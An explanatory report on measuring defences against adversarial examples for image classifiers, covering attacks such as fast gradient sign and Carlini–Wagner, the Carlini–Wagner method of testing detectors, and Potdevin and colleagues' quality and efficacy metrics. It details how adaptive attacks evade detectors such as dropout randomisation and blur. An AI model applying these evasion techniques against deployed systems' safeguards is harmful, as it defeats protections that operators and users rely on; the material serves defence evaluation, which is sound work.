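# Quality and efficacy: two separate measures of a defence against adversarial examples

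## Adversarial examples and defences against them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, a person can't see that a photograph has been altered, but an image classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the new version. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and showed the effect in deep neural networks. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces the wider practice to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by editing the e-mails.

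Since 2013 researchers have proposed many defences, which are changes to a model, or to the way it runs, intended to make adversarial inputs harmless. A defence can fail by letting these inputs through or by making the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. In *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh (2019) measured the two separately, using efficacy for accuracy on adversarial inputs and quality for accuracy on ordinary ones. Both measures are easy to define, but a given score is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on who made the adversarial inputs and under what rules.

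### Classifiers, logits and accuracy

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel (three per pixel for colour), and returns one label from a fixed list. Potdevin and colleagues write it as a function h: D → {1, …, j}, where D is the set of possible images and j is the number of classes. The classifiers discussed here are mostly deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps called layers. Training on labelled images sets the network's adjustable numbers, called weights.

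The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for cat, dog and fox become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. People treat these numbers as probabilities, and the classifier returns the class with the largest one. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the largest logit determines the label. An attacker who wants a different label has to make a different logit the largest.

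Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the network gives the right class its highest score. Potdevin and colleagues ran VGG19, a large image network from 2014, on 50,000 photographs from the ImageNet collection. It labelled 35,104 of them correctly, a top-1 accuracy of about 70%. Top-5 accuracy is more lenient, since the right class need only be among the five highest-scoring. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, report 96% for another ImageNet network, Inception v3, but that is a top-5 figure and is not directly comparable with the 70%.

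### How a small change can alter the label

A clean image is one that no attacker has altered. If h labels a clean image x correctly, an adversarial example for x is an image x′ that is close to x and for which h(x′) ≠ h(x). The definition requires h to label x correctly because the attacker has achieved nothing if h was already wrong.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed how a change too small to bother a person can greatly affect even the simplest kind of classifier. As an invented example, suppose a linear classifier separates handwritten 7s from 3s in images of 28 by 28 pixels (784 pixels), with brightness running from 0 to 1. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant. A positive total means "7" and a negative one means "3". Suppose also that every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02,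 and that a clean 7 scores +1.0.

The attacker now changes every pixel by 0.1, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative. (Assume that no pixel is too close to black or white to change by that much.) Each change lowers the total by only 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, but there are 784 changes, so the total falls by 1.568, to −0.568, and the label becomes "3". If the attacker had chosen the directions by coin toss, the changes would mostly have cancelled out, and the total would typically have moved by about 0.056.

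Real models behave much like this. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 3s and 7s from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and it got 1.6% of them wrong. After they shifted each pixel by 0.25 in the damaging direction, it got 99% wrong. Szegedy and colleagues found that deep networks, too, are far more sensitive to crafted changes than to random ones. Their crafted changes, with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel, reduced accuracy on a sample of MNIST digits to 0%. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%.

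Researchers dispute whether the linear arithmetic also explains adversarial examples in deep networks, though the answer doesn't affect how defences are measured. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it does, because such networks behave largely linearly. Carlini and Wagner found some support for this: the logit of the wrong class rises almost linearly along a straight line from a clean image to an adversarial one, with a correlation above 0.9. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks depart from linearity more often in the attacker's direction than in a random one. Both findings could be true, since a line with many small kinks can still be nearly straight.

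### Measuring the size of a change

The literature mostly uses three measures of how close an image is to x, all computed from the pixel-by-pixel differences between the two images. L0 counts the pixels that differ. L2 is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel, however many pixels change.

The three can rank the same pair of attacks differently. In the example above, another attacker might change only 101 pixels, each by 0.5, choosing pixels whose values can change that much. Each change takes 0.01 off the total, and together they are just enough.

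| Change to the clean 7 | L0 | L2 | L-infinity | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 784 pixels by 0.1 | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 | −0.568 |
| 101 pixels by 0.5 | 101 | 5.0 | 0.5 | −0.01 |

The second attack is smaller by L0 but larger by L2 and L-infinity. So a defence that withstands every change below some L-infinity limit may still fail against an attacker who completely changes a few pixels. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three measures matches human perception very well. For example, shifting a detailed photograph one pixel to the left can produce a large L2 distance, though no viewer would notice the change. Some researchers also measure brightness from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255, so limits on different scales must be converted before they are compared. A limit of 16 on the second scale is about 0.06 on the first.

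### What the attacker wants, knows and may do

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are harder and often more informative. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out that on ImageNet, which has many similar classes, an untargeted attack may only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Potdevin and colleagues ran six attacks, all untargeted.

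Attackers also differ in what they know. With white-box access, the attacker can read the model's whole design and all its weights, and so compute exactly how each pixel affects each logit. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Some authors add a grey-box case for partial knowledge. Restricting attackers to black-box access gives limited protection, because adversarial examples often transfer: an image made against one network is frequently misclassified by another, even one trained on different data. An attacker can therefore train a substitute model, attack it, and use the resulting images against the original. Kurakin and colleagues showed something similar with a phone app whose model they had not used to make the attack. The app recognised a printed photograph of a washing machine but mislabelled the altered prints.

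Most evaluations assume white-box access. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that white-box access allows the strongest attacks and therefore the most accurate measure of a defence's robustness. However, an attacker described as white-box may know everything about the model and nothing about the defence around it. Potdevin and colleagues, for example, describe an attacker who can read the architecture and weights but not the random seeds on which their defences rely.

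A threat model specifies all this in advance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides it into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, where capabilities cover the changes the attacker is allowed to make. Potdevin and colleagues instead list the exposed parts of the system separately and put knowledge under capabilities. A simple threat model might specify an untargeted, white-box attack that changes no pixel by more than 0.1.

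Without a threat model, a claim of security is either too easy to refute or impossible to refute. Suppose a designer says only that a defended model resists attack. If any change is allowed, a critic can refute the claim by swapping the photograph for one of a different object. If the designer may rule out attackers after the fact, no successful attack will ever count against the claim. Attack success rates, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, also need a threat model to be meaningful. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing these rates across different threat models, and the warning applies equally to image classifiers. For example, a 30% success rate for targeted attacks is not the same result as a 30% rate for untargeted ones.

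### Six attacks

Six methods of making adversarial examples recur in this report. Most use the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how fast some quantity would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The quantity is usually the loss, which is large when the network assigns a low probability to the correct label.

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every pixel by the same amount ε, in a single step, in whichever direction raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss). This is the attack in the worked example, applied to a network. The basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues takes many smaller steps of this kind. After each step, it resets any pixel that is more than ε from its original value to the nearest value within that limit.

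The other four attacks try to keep the change small. L-BFGS, named after the optimisation routine that Szegedy and colleagues used, looks for the image nearest to x in L2 distance that receives a chosen wrong label, trading distance against loss. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduced, treats the classifier as linear, computes the shortest step to the nearest boundary between classes, takes it, and repeats until the label changes. On small images its changes were about a fifth the size of those from fast gradient sign, so an evaluator who relied on fast gradient sign would think a model several times more robust than it is. The saliency map attack, which measures the change by L0, picks out the pixels with the most influence on the target class and alters them a few at a time. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), which introduced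 it, reports a 97% success rate with changes to 4.02% of the input values on average. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the size of the change together with a penalty computed from the logits, and it has become a standard test of new defences.

### Kinds of defence

Some defences retrain the model. The best known is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the network their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a network's error rate on fast gradient sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. This is a large gain, but only against a single one-step attack, and the retrained network was still highly confident when it was wrong. Another retraining defence, defensive distillation, trains a second network on the softened probabilities that a first network outputs. Its early results looked very good, but they did not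 hold up when Carlini and Wagner attacked it.

Other defences leave the training unchanged and alter the input or the weights each time the model runs, usually by adding random noise. They are easy to add to a model already in use. The noise is meant to disrupt the attacker's carefully chosen pattern, and the worked example suggests when it might. Random noise of typical size 0.1 on every pixel moves the total by about 0.056. That is too little to correct the first altered image, at −0.568. The second, at −0.01, is only just over the line and would go back to "7" in roughly 43% of draws. But the same noise can also push clean images over a boundary if they lie close to it.

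A third approach is to detect adversarial inputs and refuse to label them. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* called this an open problem in 2015. This approach is also awkward to score, since a refusal is neither a right label nor a wrong one.

Potdevin and colleagues treat a defence d as a function that takes a classifier h and returns another classifier, which they write h+d. The plus sign means "with d applied". Here h is the base model, the trained classifier before any defence is applied, and h+d is the defended model. On their definition, h+d accepts the same images as h and chooses from the same labels. Noise defences fit this definition directly, and retraining fits if the retrained network counts as h+d. A detector that can output "rejected" fits only with a further convention.

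Suppose someone proposes a defence d and reports that h+d correctly labels 80% of a set of adversarial examples that h always mislabels. This result alone doesn't show that the defence is worth using. A prospective user would also want to know how the examples were made, whether they were designed to fool h or h+d, and how h+d performs on ordinary photographs, which make up nearly all the inputs to most systems.

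## How Carlini and Wagner test a defence

An attack on a defended model can fail because the defence is good or because the attack is poor, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed their method of testing defences to address this problem. In 2016 they developed an attack strong enough that its failure would be evidence that the defence is good. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), they used it against ten published defences and gave advice for testing new ones.

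An attack can only show that a model is weak. Each adversarial example proves that some image lies at most a certain distance from one the model mislabels, but the attack may have missed a nearer one. The measured distance is therefore an upper bound on the model's robustness, and a poor attack gives a bound too loose to be useful. A proof that no adversarial example exists within some distance would be better evidence. Carlini and Wagner considered such proofs much harder to produce, and every attempt they knew of in 2016 relied on approximations.

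### The attack as a minimisation problem

Like L-BFGS, the attack looks for the image x′ nearest to a clean image x that receives a chosen wrong label t. Optimisation software can't easily handle the condition on the label, because small changes to an image usually leave the label alone until one of them suddenly flips it. Carlini and Wagner turn the condition into a penalty and minimise a sum:

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

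The first term is the squared L2 distance between the two images. The second is a constant c times a loss ℓ, which measures how far x′ still is from receiving the target label:

ℓ(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for class i. The difference inside the brackets is the highest logit among the non-target classes minus the target's logit, so it is negative only when the target has the highest logit. The outer maximum stops the loss from falling below −κ, where the attacker chooses κ (kappa) ≥ 0.

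In the earlier example, the logits were 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for fox. If the attacker wants "dog" and κ = 0, the loss is 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. If an alteration lowers cat to 1.5 and raises dog to 1.6, the difference is −0.1 and the loss is 0. Raising dog further does not reduce the loss, so from then on the optimiser only works to bring x′ closer to x. With κ = 2, the loss would keep falling until dog led by 2.

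The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the optimiser leaves the image almost unchanged, and the network still classifies it correctly. If c is too large, the optimiser moves quickly towards the target label and stops at an image farther from x than necessary. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but found more distant images. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to find the smallest c that works, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. They run 20 rounds, with 10,000 steps of gradient descent in each.

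The attack must also produce a valid image, with pixel values between 0 and 1. It therefore searches over another variable, w, and computes each pixel as ½(tanh w + 1), which always stays in that range. Before counting a success, Carlini and Wagner round each pixel to one of the 256 levels that an ordinary image file can store, because rounding can erase changes this small.

An attack's success depends heavily on the choice of loss. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on MNIST, two of which used the same formula, one with logits and the other with softmax probabilities. In one set-up with randomly chosen target labels, the logit version found an adversarial example for every image, while the probability version did so for only 44%. This is because the target's probability hardly changes near a clean image and then rises steeply near the boundary, so no single value of c works throughout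 the search. An evaluator who used the probability version would have concluded that an undefended network resisted more than half the attacks.

With κ = 0 the attack produces low-confidence adversarial examples, which only just receive the wrong label, while larger values produce high-confidence ones. At κ = 20 the target's logit is 20 above the runner-up's, so its softmax probability is nearly 500 million times as large. High-confidence examples are further from the original image, but they transfer better to other networks. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data, attacked one, and tested the resulting examples on the other. The share that transferred rose steadily with κ and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20.

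### What a weak attack can hide

Carlini and Wagner first used this attack against defensive distillation. Its designers had reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. During training, defensive distillation divides the logits by a constant called the temperature, typically 100, and the network compensates by learning logits about 100 times larger. It drops the division when the network is in use, so softmax returns almost exactly 1 for one class and 0 for all the others. The gradients then become so small that the computer rounds them to zero. Several of the older attacks follow those gradients, so they had no direction in which to change the input.

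However, the boundaries between classes had hardly moved. Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples for every image they tried on the distilled networks. With random targets, the average L2 distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it rose from 0.33 to 0.60, an increase of over 80% but from a very small base. Raising the temperature made an older attack fail more often but had practically no effect on the distance to the nearest adversarial example that the new attack could find (a correlation of −0.05).

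This case led them to propose two tests for any new defence. The designer should apply a strong attack directly to the defended model, and should also make high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended model and check that they don't transfer to the defended one. The transfer test needs no gradients from the defended model, so it can expose a defence that merely hides them. Distillation failed this test as well, although the examples needed κ = 40 instead of 20 to transfer every time.

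### True and false positives

Most of the ten defences in the 2017 study are detectors. A detector's true positive rate is the share of adversarial examples it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags by mistake. Most detectors compute a score for each input and flag those whose score is beyond a threshold, so a user can move the threshold to raise the true positive rate if they accept a higher false positive rate.

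A single accuracy figure doesn't show how often a detector misses adversarial images and how often it flags clean ones. If half the test images are adversarial, a detector that flags 20% of the adversarial images and no clean ones is right 60% of the time. A detector that flags every adversarial image and 80% of the clean ones is also right 60% of the time. A photo service could run the first detector without inconveniencing its users, but the second would make the service useless.

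### Three adversaries

Carlini and Wagner test each defence against three attackers, who differ only in what they know:

- The zero-knowledge adversary doesn't know that a defence exists and attacks the base model h.
- The perfect-knowledge adversary knows the defence and all its parameters, and tries to fool the classifier and the detector at once.
- The limited-knowledge adversary knows what kind of defence is in place and how its owner trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

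The zero-knowledge test comes first because it is the easiest to pass. A detector that misses examples from an attacker who isn't trying to evade it will do no better against one who is. The test served as a quick filter in 2017, but Carlini and several co-authors expressed regret about it in their 2019 guidance.

The perfect-knowledge test comes next. It uses an adaptive attack, which someone designs against the defended model, knowing how the defence works. The attacker needs a new loss that is low only when x′ receives the target label t and also gets past the detector. For a separate detector network with output D(x), positive for "adversarial" and negative for "clean", Carlini and Wagner add an extra class whose logit is (D(x) + 1) times the classifier's highest logit. If the highest logit is 8, a D(x) of 0.5 gives the extra class a logit of 12, which makes it the top class, while a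 D(x) of −0.5 gives it a logit of 4, which leaves the original top class in place. They then run their usual attack on this combined classifier, and any image that it labels t has fooled both the original classifier and the detector.

Carlini and Wagner run the limited-knowledge test last, and only on a defence that resisted the zero-knowledge attack but failed against the perfect-knowledge one. Other defences don't need the test, because an attacker with partial knowledge can use any zero-knowledge attack that works, and should fail wherever a fully informed attacker fails. In the test, the attacker trains a substitute for the defended model on separate data and relies on adversarial examples transferring from the substitute to the defended model.

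### Four of the ten defences

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues, describes a classifier with an additional class for adversarial inputs. Testing neural networks with the fast gradient sign and saliency map attacks, they reported that the defence detected more than 80% of adversarial examples and that those it missed needed perturbations 150% larger. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence for MNIST and trained it on examples from their own stronger attack. Against an attacker unaware of the defence, it did even better, detecting 98.5% of adversarial examples and correctly labelling half of the rest. When they attacked the defended model itself, they succeeded every time, with only about 10% more distortion (the L2 distance between the clean and altered images) than on the base model. Keeping the trained model secret did not help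 much. An attacker with a substitute model succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as on a network without the defence, and needed only 4% more distortion.

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector network to an inner layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier, so it used the classifier's intermediate results instead of the pixels. They had already considered an attacker who knows about the detector, whom they called a dynamic adversary, and proposed training the detector against such attacks. Carlini and Wagner report results only for the basic version. It detected 99% of examples from simple attacks. Against Carlini and Wagner's own attack, with the attacker still unaware of the detector, it had a true positive rate of 81% and a false positive rate of 28%. Carlini and Wagner found the detector very hard to train and reported the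 best version they could get, so a more skilful attempt might have done somewhat better.

A false positive rate of 28% would rule out most uses. If 100 of every 100,000 incoming images are adversarial, this detector flags 81 of them and about 28,000 clean ones. These figures are for an attacker who isn't trying to evade the detector. The perfect-knowledge attack fooled both the classifier and the detector with 34% more distortion, and the altered images still looked the same as the originals.

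The third defence, from Xin Li and Fuxin Li, replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it before running the classifier. This mean blur undid 80% of low-confidence adversarial examples. High-confidence examples survived it but required three times the distortion. A convolutional layer, the basic component of most image networks, can perform the same averaging, so an attacker who knows about the blur can treat it as an extra first layer and attack the whole network. When Carlini and Wagner did so, they needed no more distortion than on the base model.

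Dropout randomisation was the hardest defence to beat. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Reuben Feinman and colleagues left it on after training, ran the same image through the network many times, and flagged the image if the outputs varied too much. Their uncertainty score adds up the variance of each class's probability across the runs. Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs and, for the simpler attacks on MNIST, a threshold of 0.02. If the network confidently classifies an image as "7" in 29 runs and "3" in one, the score is about 0.064, so one differing run is enough to flag the image. At this threshold, the detector caught 96% of examples from fast gradient sign and the saliency map attack, with under 1% false positives. Against the zero-knowledge version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, it caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

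Carlini and Wagner's first perfect-knowledge attack on dropout reused the extra-class construction and failed, with the detector catching 60% of the adversarial images. They traced the failure to the uncertainty score, which depends on probabilities instead of logits and so caused the same problem with c as before. They then drew multiple copies of the network, each with its random choices fixed, and minimised the sum of the ordinary losses over all of them. An image that fools enough fixed copies will probably also fool a new random one. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, though it needed far more distortion than the attacks on the other three defences.

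An evaluator who had stopped at the first attempt could have reported in good faith that the defence catches 60% of fully informed attacks. This weakens the case for the 2017 rule, which skips the transfer test after a perfect-knowledge attack fails. An attacker who knows more can do everything that a less informed one can, but a particular perfect-knowledge attack may fail because its loss function is poor, while a limited-knowledge attack, which works by transfer, might still succeed. The 2016 advice to run a transfer test on every defence is safer here.

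### The five recommendations

None of the ten defences withstood a perfect-knowledge attack, and six had already done much worse than their designers believed against an unaware one. Carlini and Wagner ended with five recommendations, and remarked that most of the papers they had examined followed none of them:

1. Test with the strongest known attacks. Fast gradient sign and the saliency map attack are acceptable as a first check only.
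2. Show that an attacker who knows the defence can't evade it.
3. Report true and false positive rates, and at least the true positive rate at 1% false positives. A curve that plots one rate against the other at every threshold is better still.
4. Test on more than MNIST.
5. Release the source code. For seven of the ten defences Carlini and Wagner could not get any, even after asking, and had to rebuild them.

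The advice about MNIST came from two detectors whose results there did not carry over to CIFAR-10. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had noticed that adversarial digits differ statistically from clean ones. Carlini and Wagner confirmed the difference and traced it to the border pixels of MNIST digits, which are almost always exactly zero and which typical attacks make slightly brighter. The difference vanished on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border. The other detector, kernel density estimation, flags an image if its inner representation is unlike those of training images with the same label. It did well on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images were, by this measure, more typical of their class than the clean images they were made from.

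Recent work on detectors has adopted the third recommendation in various forms. *NeuroTrace* (2026) reports the true positive rate at 1% false positives. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, uses clean images to set the threshold for a target false positive rate of 2% before scoring any detections. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) shows why both rates are needed. Its two detectors catch at least 98.8% of adversarial ImageNet photographs, but it claims only that their false positive rates stay under 55%.

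Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, also followed the advice about informed attackers and aimed a separate attack at each detector. Their own detector is a second network that checks the classifier's answer, with a threshold that rejects about 5% of clean images. On CIFAR-10, it missed 57% of adversarial examples from projected gradient descent, a close relative of the basic iterative method. Four older types of detector missed between 98% and 100% under attacks of the same kind. The new detector is clearly better, but it also missed 96% of the examples from a Carlini–Wagner-style attack. Its training covered only changes with a small L-infinity size, whereas this attack keeps the L2 distance small.

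### Distance as the main result

Carlini and Wagner mostly measure the strength of a defence by the mean distance to the adversarial examples that their attack finds. Their attack puts no fixed limit on the change, so it nearly always succeeds, and success rates near 100% would do little to distinguish the defences. The table gives the mean L2 distances from the 2017 study. The last column converts them into the typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel value, on the scale from 0 to 255.

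| Defence | Images | Base model | Defended model, informed attacker | Typical change per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean blur | MNIST | 2.05 | no increase | 19 → 19 |
| Grosse's extra class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 19 → 21 |
| Dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 19 → 34 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 19 → 35 |
| Metzen's detector | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 0.8 → 1 |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 | 1 → 5 |

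Carlini and Wagner call dropout's 3.68 the largest distortion that any defence required, but their figure for kernel density on MNIST is slightly higher. The case for dropout as the strongest of the ten rests on CIFAR-10, where it multiplied the required distortion by about five and kernel density didn't work at all. Even there, a typical change of 5 levels out of 255 is too small for a person to notice, so a defence can increase the required distortion fivefold and still leave every image open to an invisible attack.

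A user also can't work out from a mean distance how many attacks a defence would stop. Suppose two defended models are each tested on four images. The nearest adversarial examples are at distances 2, 2, 2 and 2 for the first model, and 0.5, 0.5, 3.5 and 3.5 for the second. Both means are 2. If an attacker can't exceed a distance of 1 without being noticed, the first model is safe on all four images and the second on only two.

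The study also reports each defence's effect on clean data, but the measure varies by defence. For detectors it is the false positive rate. On CIFAR-10, Grosse's defence had to flag 40% of clean images to catch 70% of adversarial ones. Li and Li's detector, which rejects an image if it fails any one of a chain of checks, flagged 92% of clean images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner attached Metzen's detector to a classifier that labels 91.5% of clean images correctly. If the detector is equally likely to flag correctly and incorrectly labelled clean images, a false positive rate of 28% means that about 66% of clean images are both labelled correctly and let through.

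Dimensionality reduction lowers accuracy. Arjun Bhagoji and colleagues proposed classifying each MNIST digit using only a small number of principal components, the directions in which the images vary most. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 such models. The one with 25 components was nearly three times as robust as the one with all 784. Models with more than 25 components reached 97% accuracy or higher on clean digits, but accuracy dropped with fewer than 25. An ordinary convolutional network without any defence was both more accurate, at 99.5%, and harder to attack. Carlini and Wagner give no accuracy on clean images for the mean blur, although blurring could easily cause a model to misclassify some images it would otherwise get right.

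Someone choosing between a blur, a detector and a noise defence can't directly compare them when one is reported with a false positive rate, another with an accuracy and the third with no number. They would also want to know what share of adversarial examples each defended model labels correctly, and the 80% for the mean blur is one of the few results in the study that comes close to this. Potdevin and colleagues write that they incorporate Carlini and Wagner's methodology and "extend it regarding additional metrics", two of which are the shares of clean and adversarial images labelled correctly.

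## The definitions of quality and efficacy

Quality and efficacy are both top-1 accuracies of the defended model, and Potdevin and colleagues compute them with the same counting function. Most of the difficulty in interpreting them comes from which images are counted.

### The two formulas

The test data is a sequence S of pairs, each made up of an image and its true label, and |S| is the number of pairs. The defended model h+d gives every image in S a label, and (h+d)(S) is the resulting sequence of labels. The function M(L, S) goes through a sequence of labels L and counts the positions at which the label equals the true label in S. Quality is

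Q(d) = M((h+d)(S), S) / |S|

For efficacy, an attacker A takes the images in S and makes adversarial examples against the base model h. These form the sequence A_h(S), and efficacy is

E(d) = M((h+d)(A_h(S)), S) / |A_h(S)|

M compares the defended model's labels for the attacker's images with the true labels in S. Each image in A_h(S) also comes with the wrong label the attacker wants, but M does not use that label.

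Here is an invented example with four images:

| Image | True label | h+d on the clean image | Label the attacker wants | h+d on the altered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | dog | cat |
| 2 | dog | dog | fox | fox |
| 3 | fox | dog | cat | fox |
| 4 | cat | cat | dog | fox |

Quality is 3/4 and efficacy is 2/4. Image 4 counts against efficacy even though the attacker wanted "dog" and got "fox". Image 3 counts towards efficacy even though the defended model gets the clean version wrong, which can easily happen when a defence adds random noise. The two scores therefore don't determine how many images the model gets right in both clean and adversarial form. Here it gets one in four right in both, but the same scores would allow up to two in four. The possible range is narrower when both scores are high. With a quality of 0.98 and an efficacy of 0.80 on the same images, the fraction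 right in both forms is between 0.78 and 0.80.

Potdevin and colleagues write a defence's quality as Q with subscripts h and S, for the base model and the test set, and its efficacy as E with subscripts h, A and S, where A is the attack. Saying that a defence has an efficacy of 0.8 is therefore incomplete without naming the attack. Neither formula includes the size of the attacker's changes. Nowotka (2019) gives the same two formulas in the slides for a talk, *Evaluating Robust Neural Networks*, and defines an adversarial example as one within a distance ε of the original. Potdevin and colleagues require only that the distance be low. In practice the limit depends on the attack and its settings, which an evaluator has to report alongside the score.

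Comparing the labels with S also assumes that the attacker hasn't changed what the picture shows. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, call this the proximity assumption and expect it to hold almost always for small changes. It can fail, though, if pictures that are close in distance don't look alike. Kotyan and Vargas (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, constructed an altered picture that a person can't recognise, although its L2 distance from the original is smaller than a change to a single pixel can produce. Mislabelling such a picture lowers a defended model's efficacy, even though a person would make the same error.

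### What the pair adds to the earlier method

Potdevin and colleagues add four properties of a good defence to Carlini and Wagner's methodology: efficacy, quality, robustness and efficiency. They call a randomised defence robust if a single adversarial example fools only a few installations of it. Efficiency refers to the extra time and memory that the defence needs. They say they know of no earlier effort to state such properties explicitly.

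They give themselves a little too much credit for quality. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* had already asked researchers, in February 2019, to report a model's accuracy when it is not under attack. It explained that if attacks are rare and errors on adversarial inputs do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable. Nowotka's slides recommend reading that guidance.

The more useful addition is a common scale, which Carlini and Wagner's study of ten defences lacked. The same two measures now apply to every defence that returns a label, whatever it does to the image or the weights. They can't score detectors, which made up most of that study, without a rule for scoring refusals.

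### Defences that do nothing, guess or reverse

Some deliberately useless defences show why one number isn't enough. The simplest leaves the base model unchanged, so h+d is h. On the test set Potdevin and colleagues used, this defence has a quality of 1, because they kept only images that h labels correctly. Its efficacy is 0, because A_h(S) contains only images that h mislabels.

Another useless defence ignores the image and picks one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels at random. It is right about one time in 1,000 on both clean and adversarial images, so its quality and efficacy are both about 0.001. Potdevin and colleagues informally call a defence effective if h+d is more accurate than h on adversarial inputs. Random guessing meets this definition because h's accuracy on those inputs is 0. An evaluator therefore has to consider both how large a defence's efficacy is and what its quality is.

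How good a score is also depends on the number of classes. If the defence tossed a coin to choose labels for the earlier classifier that separates 3s from 7s, its quality and efficacy would both be about 0.5. An efficacy of 0.5 is therefore no better than guessing when there are two classes, though it would be a real achievement with 1,000.

When there are only two labels, a defence can reverse every answer of the base model h. Since h is wrong on every image in A_h(S), the reversed answers are all right and the defence has an efficacy of 1. But it also mislabels every clean image that h labels correctly, so its quality on a filtered test set is 0. Ranking defences by efficacy alone would put it above every real one.

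An unchanged model has an efficacy of 0 by construction, so efficacy doesn't need the baseline correction that some other evaluations use. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), for example, runs each attack on an undefended network first and subtracts that network's accuracy from the defended network's, because black-box examples often fail even without a defence. If the undefended network already classifies 85% of them correctly, a further 10 points may be a good result, but if it classifies 40% correctly, the paper's standard is a gain of at least 25 points.

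### A test set that the base model gets entirely right

The formula for quality works with any S. The restriction to images that h labels correctly comes from the experiment. Potdevin and colleagues used a version of VGG19 that takes 224 × 224 pixel images, so they scaled every photograph and cropped it to its centre. Because cropping can remove the object that the label refers to, they discarded every photograph that VGG19 mislabelled after cropping, which left 35,104 of the 50,000. This also removed VGG19's other errors, which they describe as a pleasant side effect.

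Testing only on images that h labels correctly makes sense for efficacy, because an adversarial example must start from such an image under the paper's definition. But this filter changes quality into the share of h's correct answers that the defended model, h+d, keeps. The informal definition of high quality allows h+d to be more accurate than h, but h already scores 1 on this test set, so no defence can do better.

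A quality of 0.98 means that the defended model labels about 34,402 of the 35,104 images correctly. That is 68.8% of the original 50,000, compared with 70.2% for the base model. Nobody can say from the quality score how it does on the other 14,896 photographs. If r is the share of them that it gets right, then

accuracy on all 50,000 = 0.688 + 0.298 × r

With r = 0, the defence lowers accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. With r = 0.047, accuracy doesn't change, because the defended model newly gets about 702 images right, which offsets the 702 it newly gets wrong. With a larger r, the defended model is more accurate than the base model even though the defence's quality is below 1. A value of 0.047 is plausible for a noise defence, since noise can also push a discarded photograph over a nearby boundary into the correct class.

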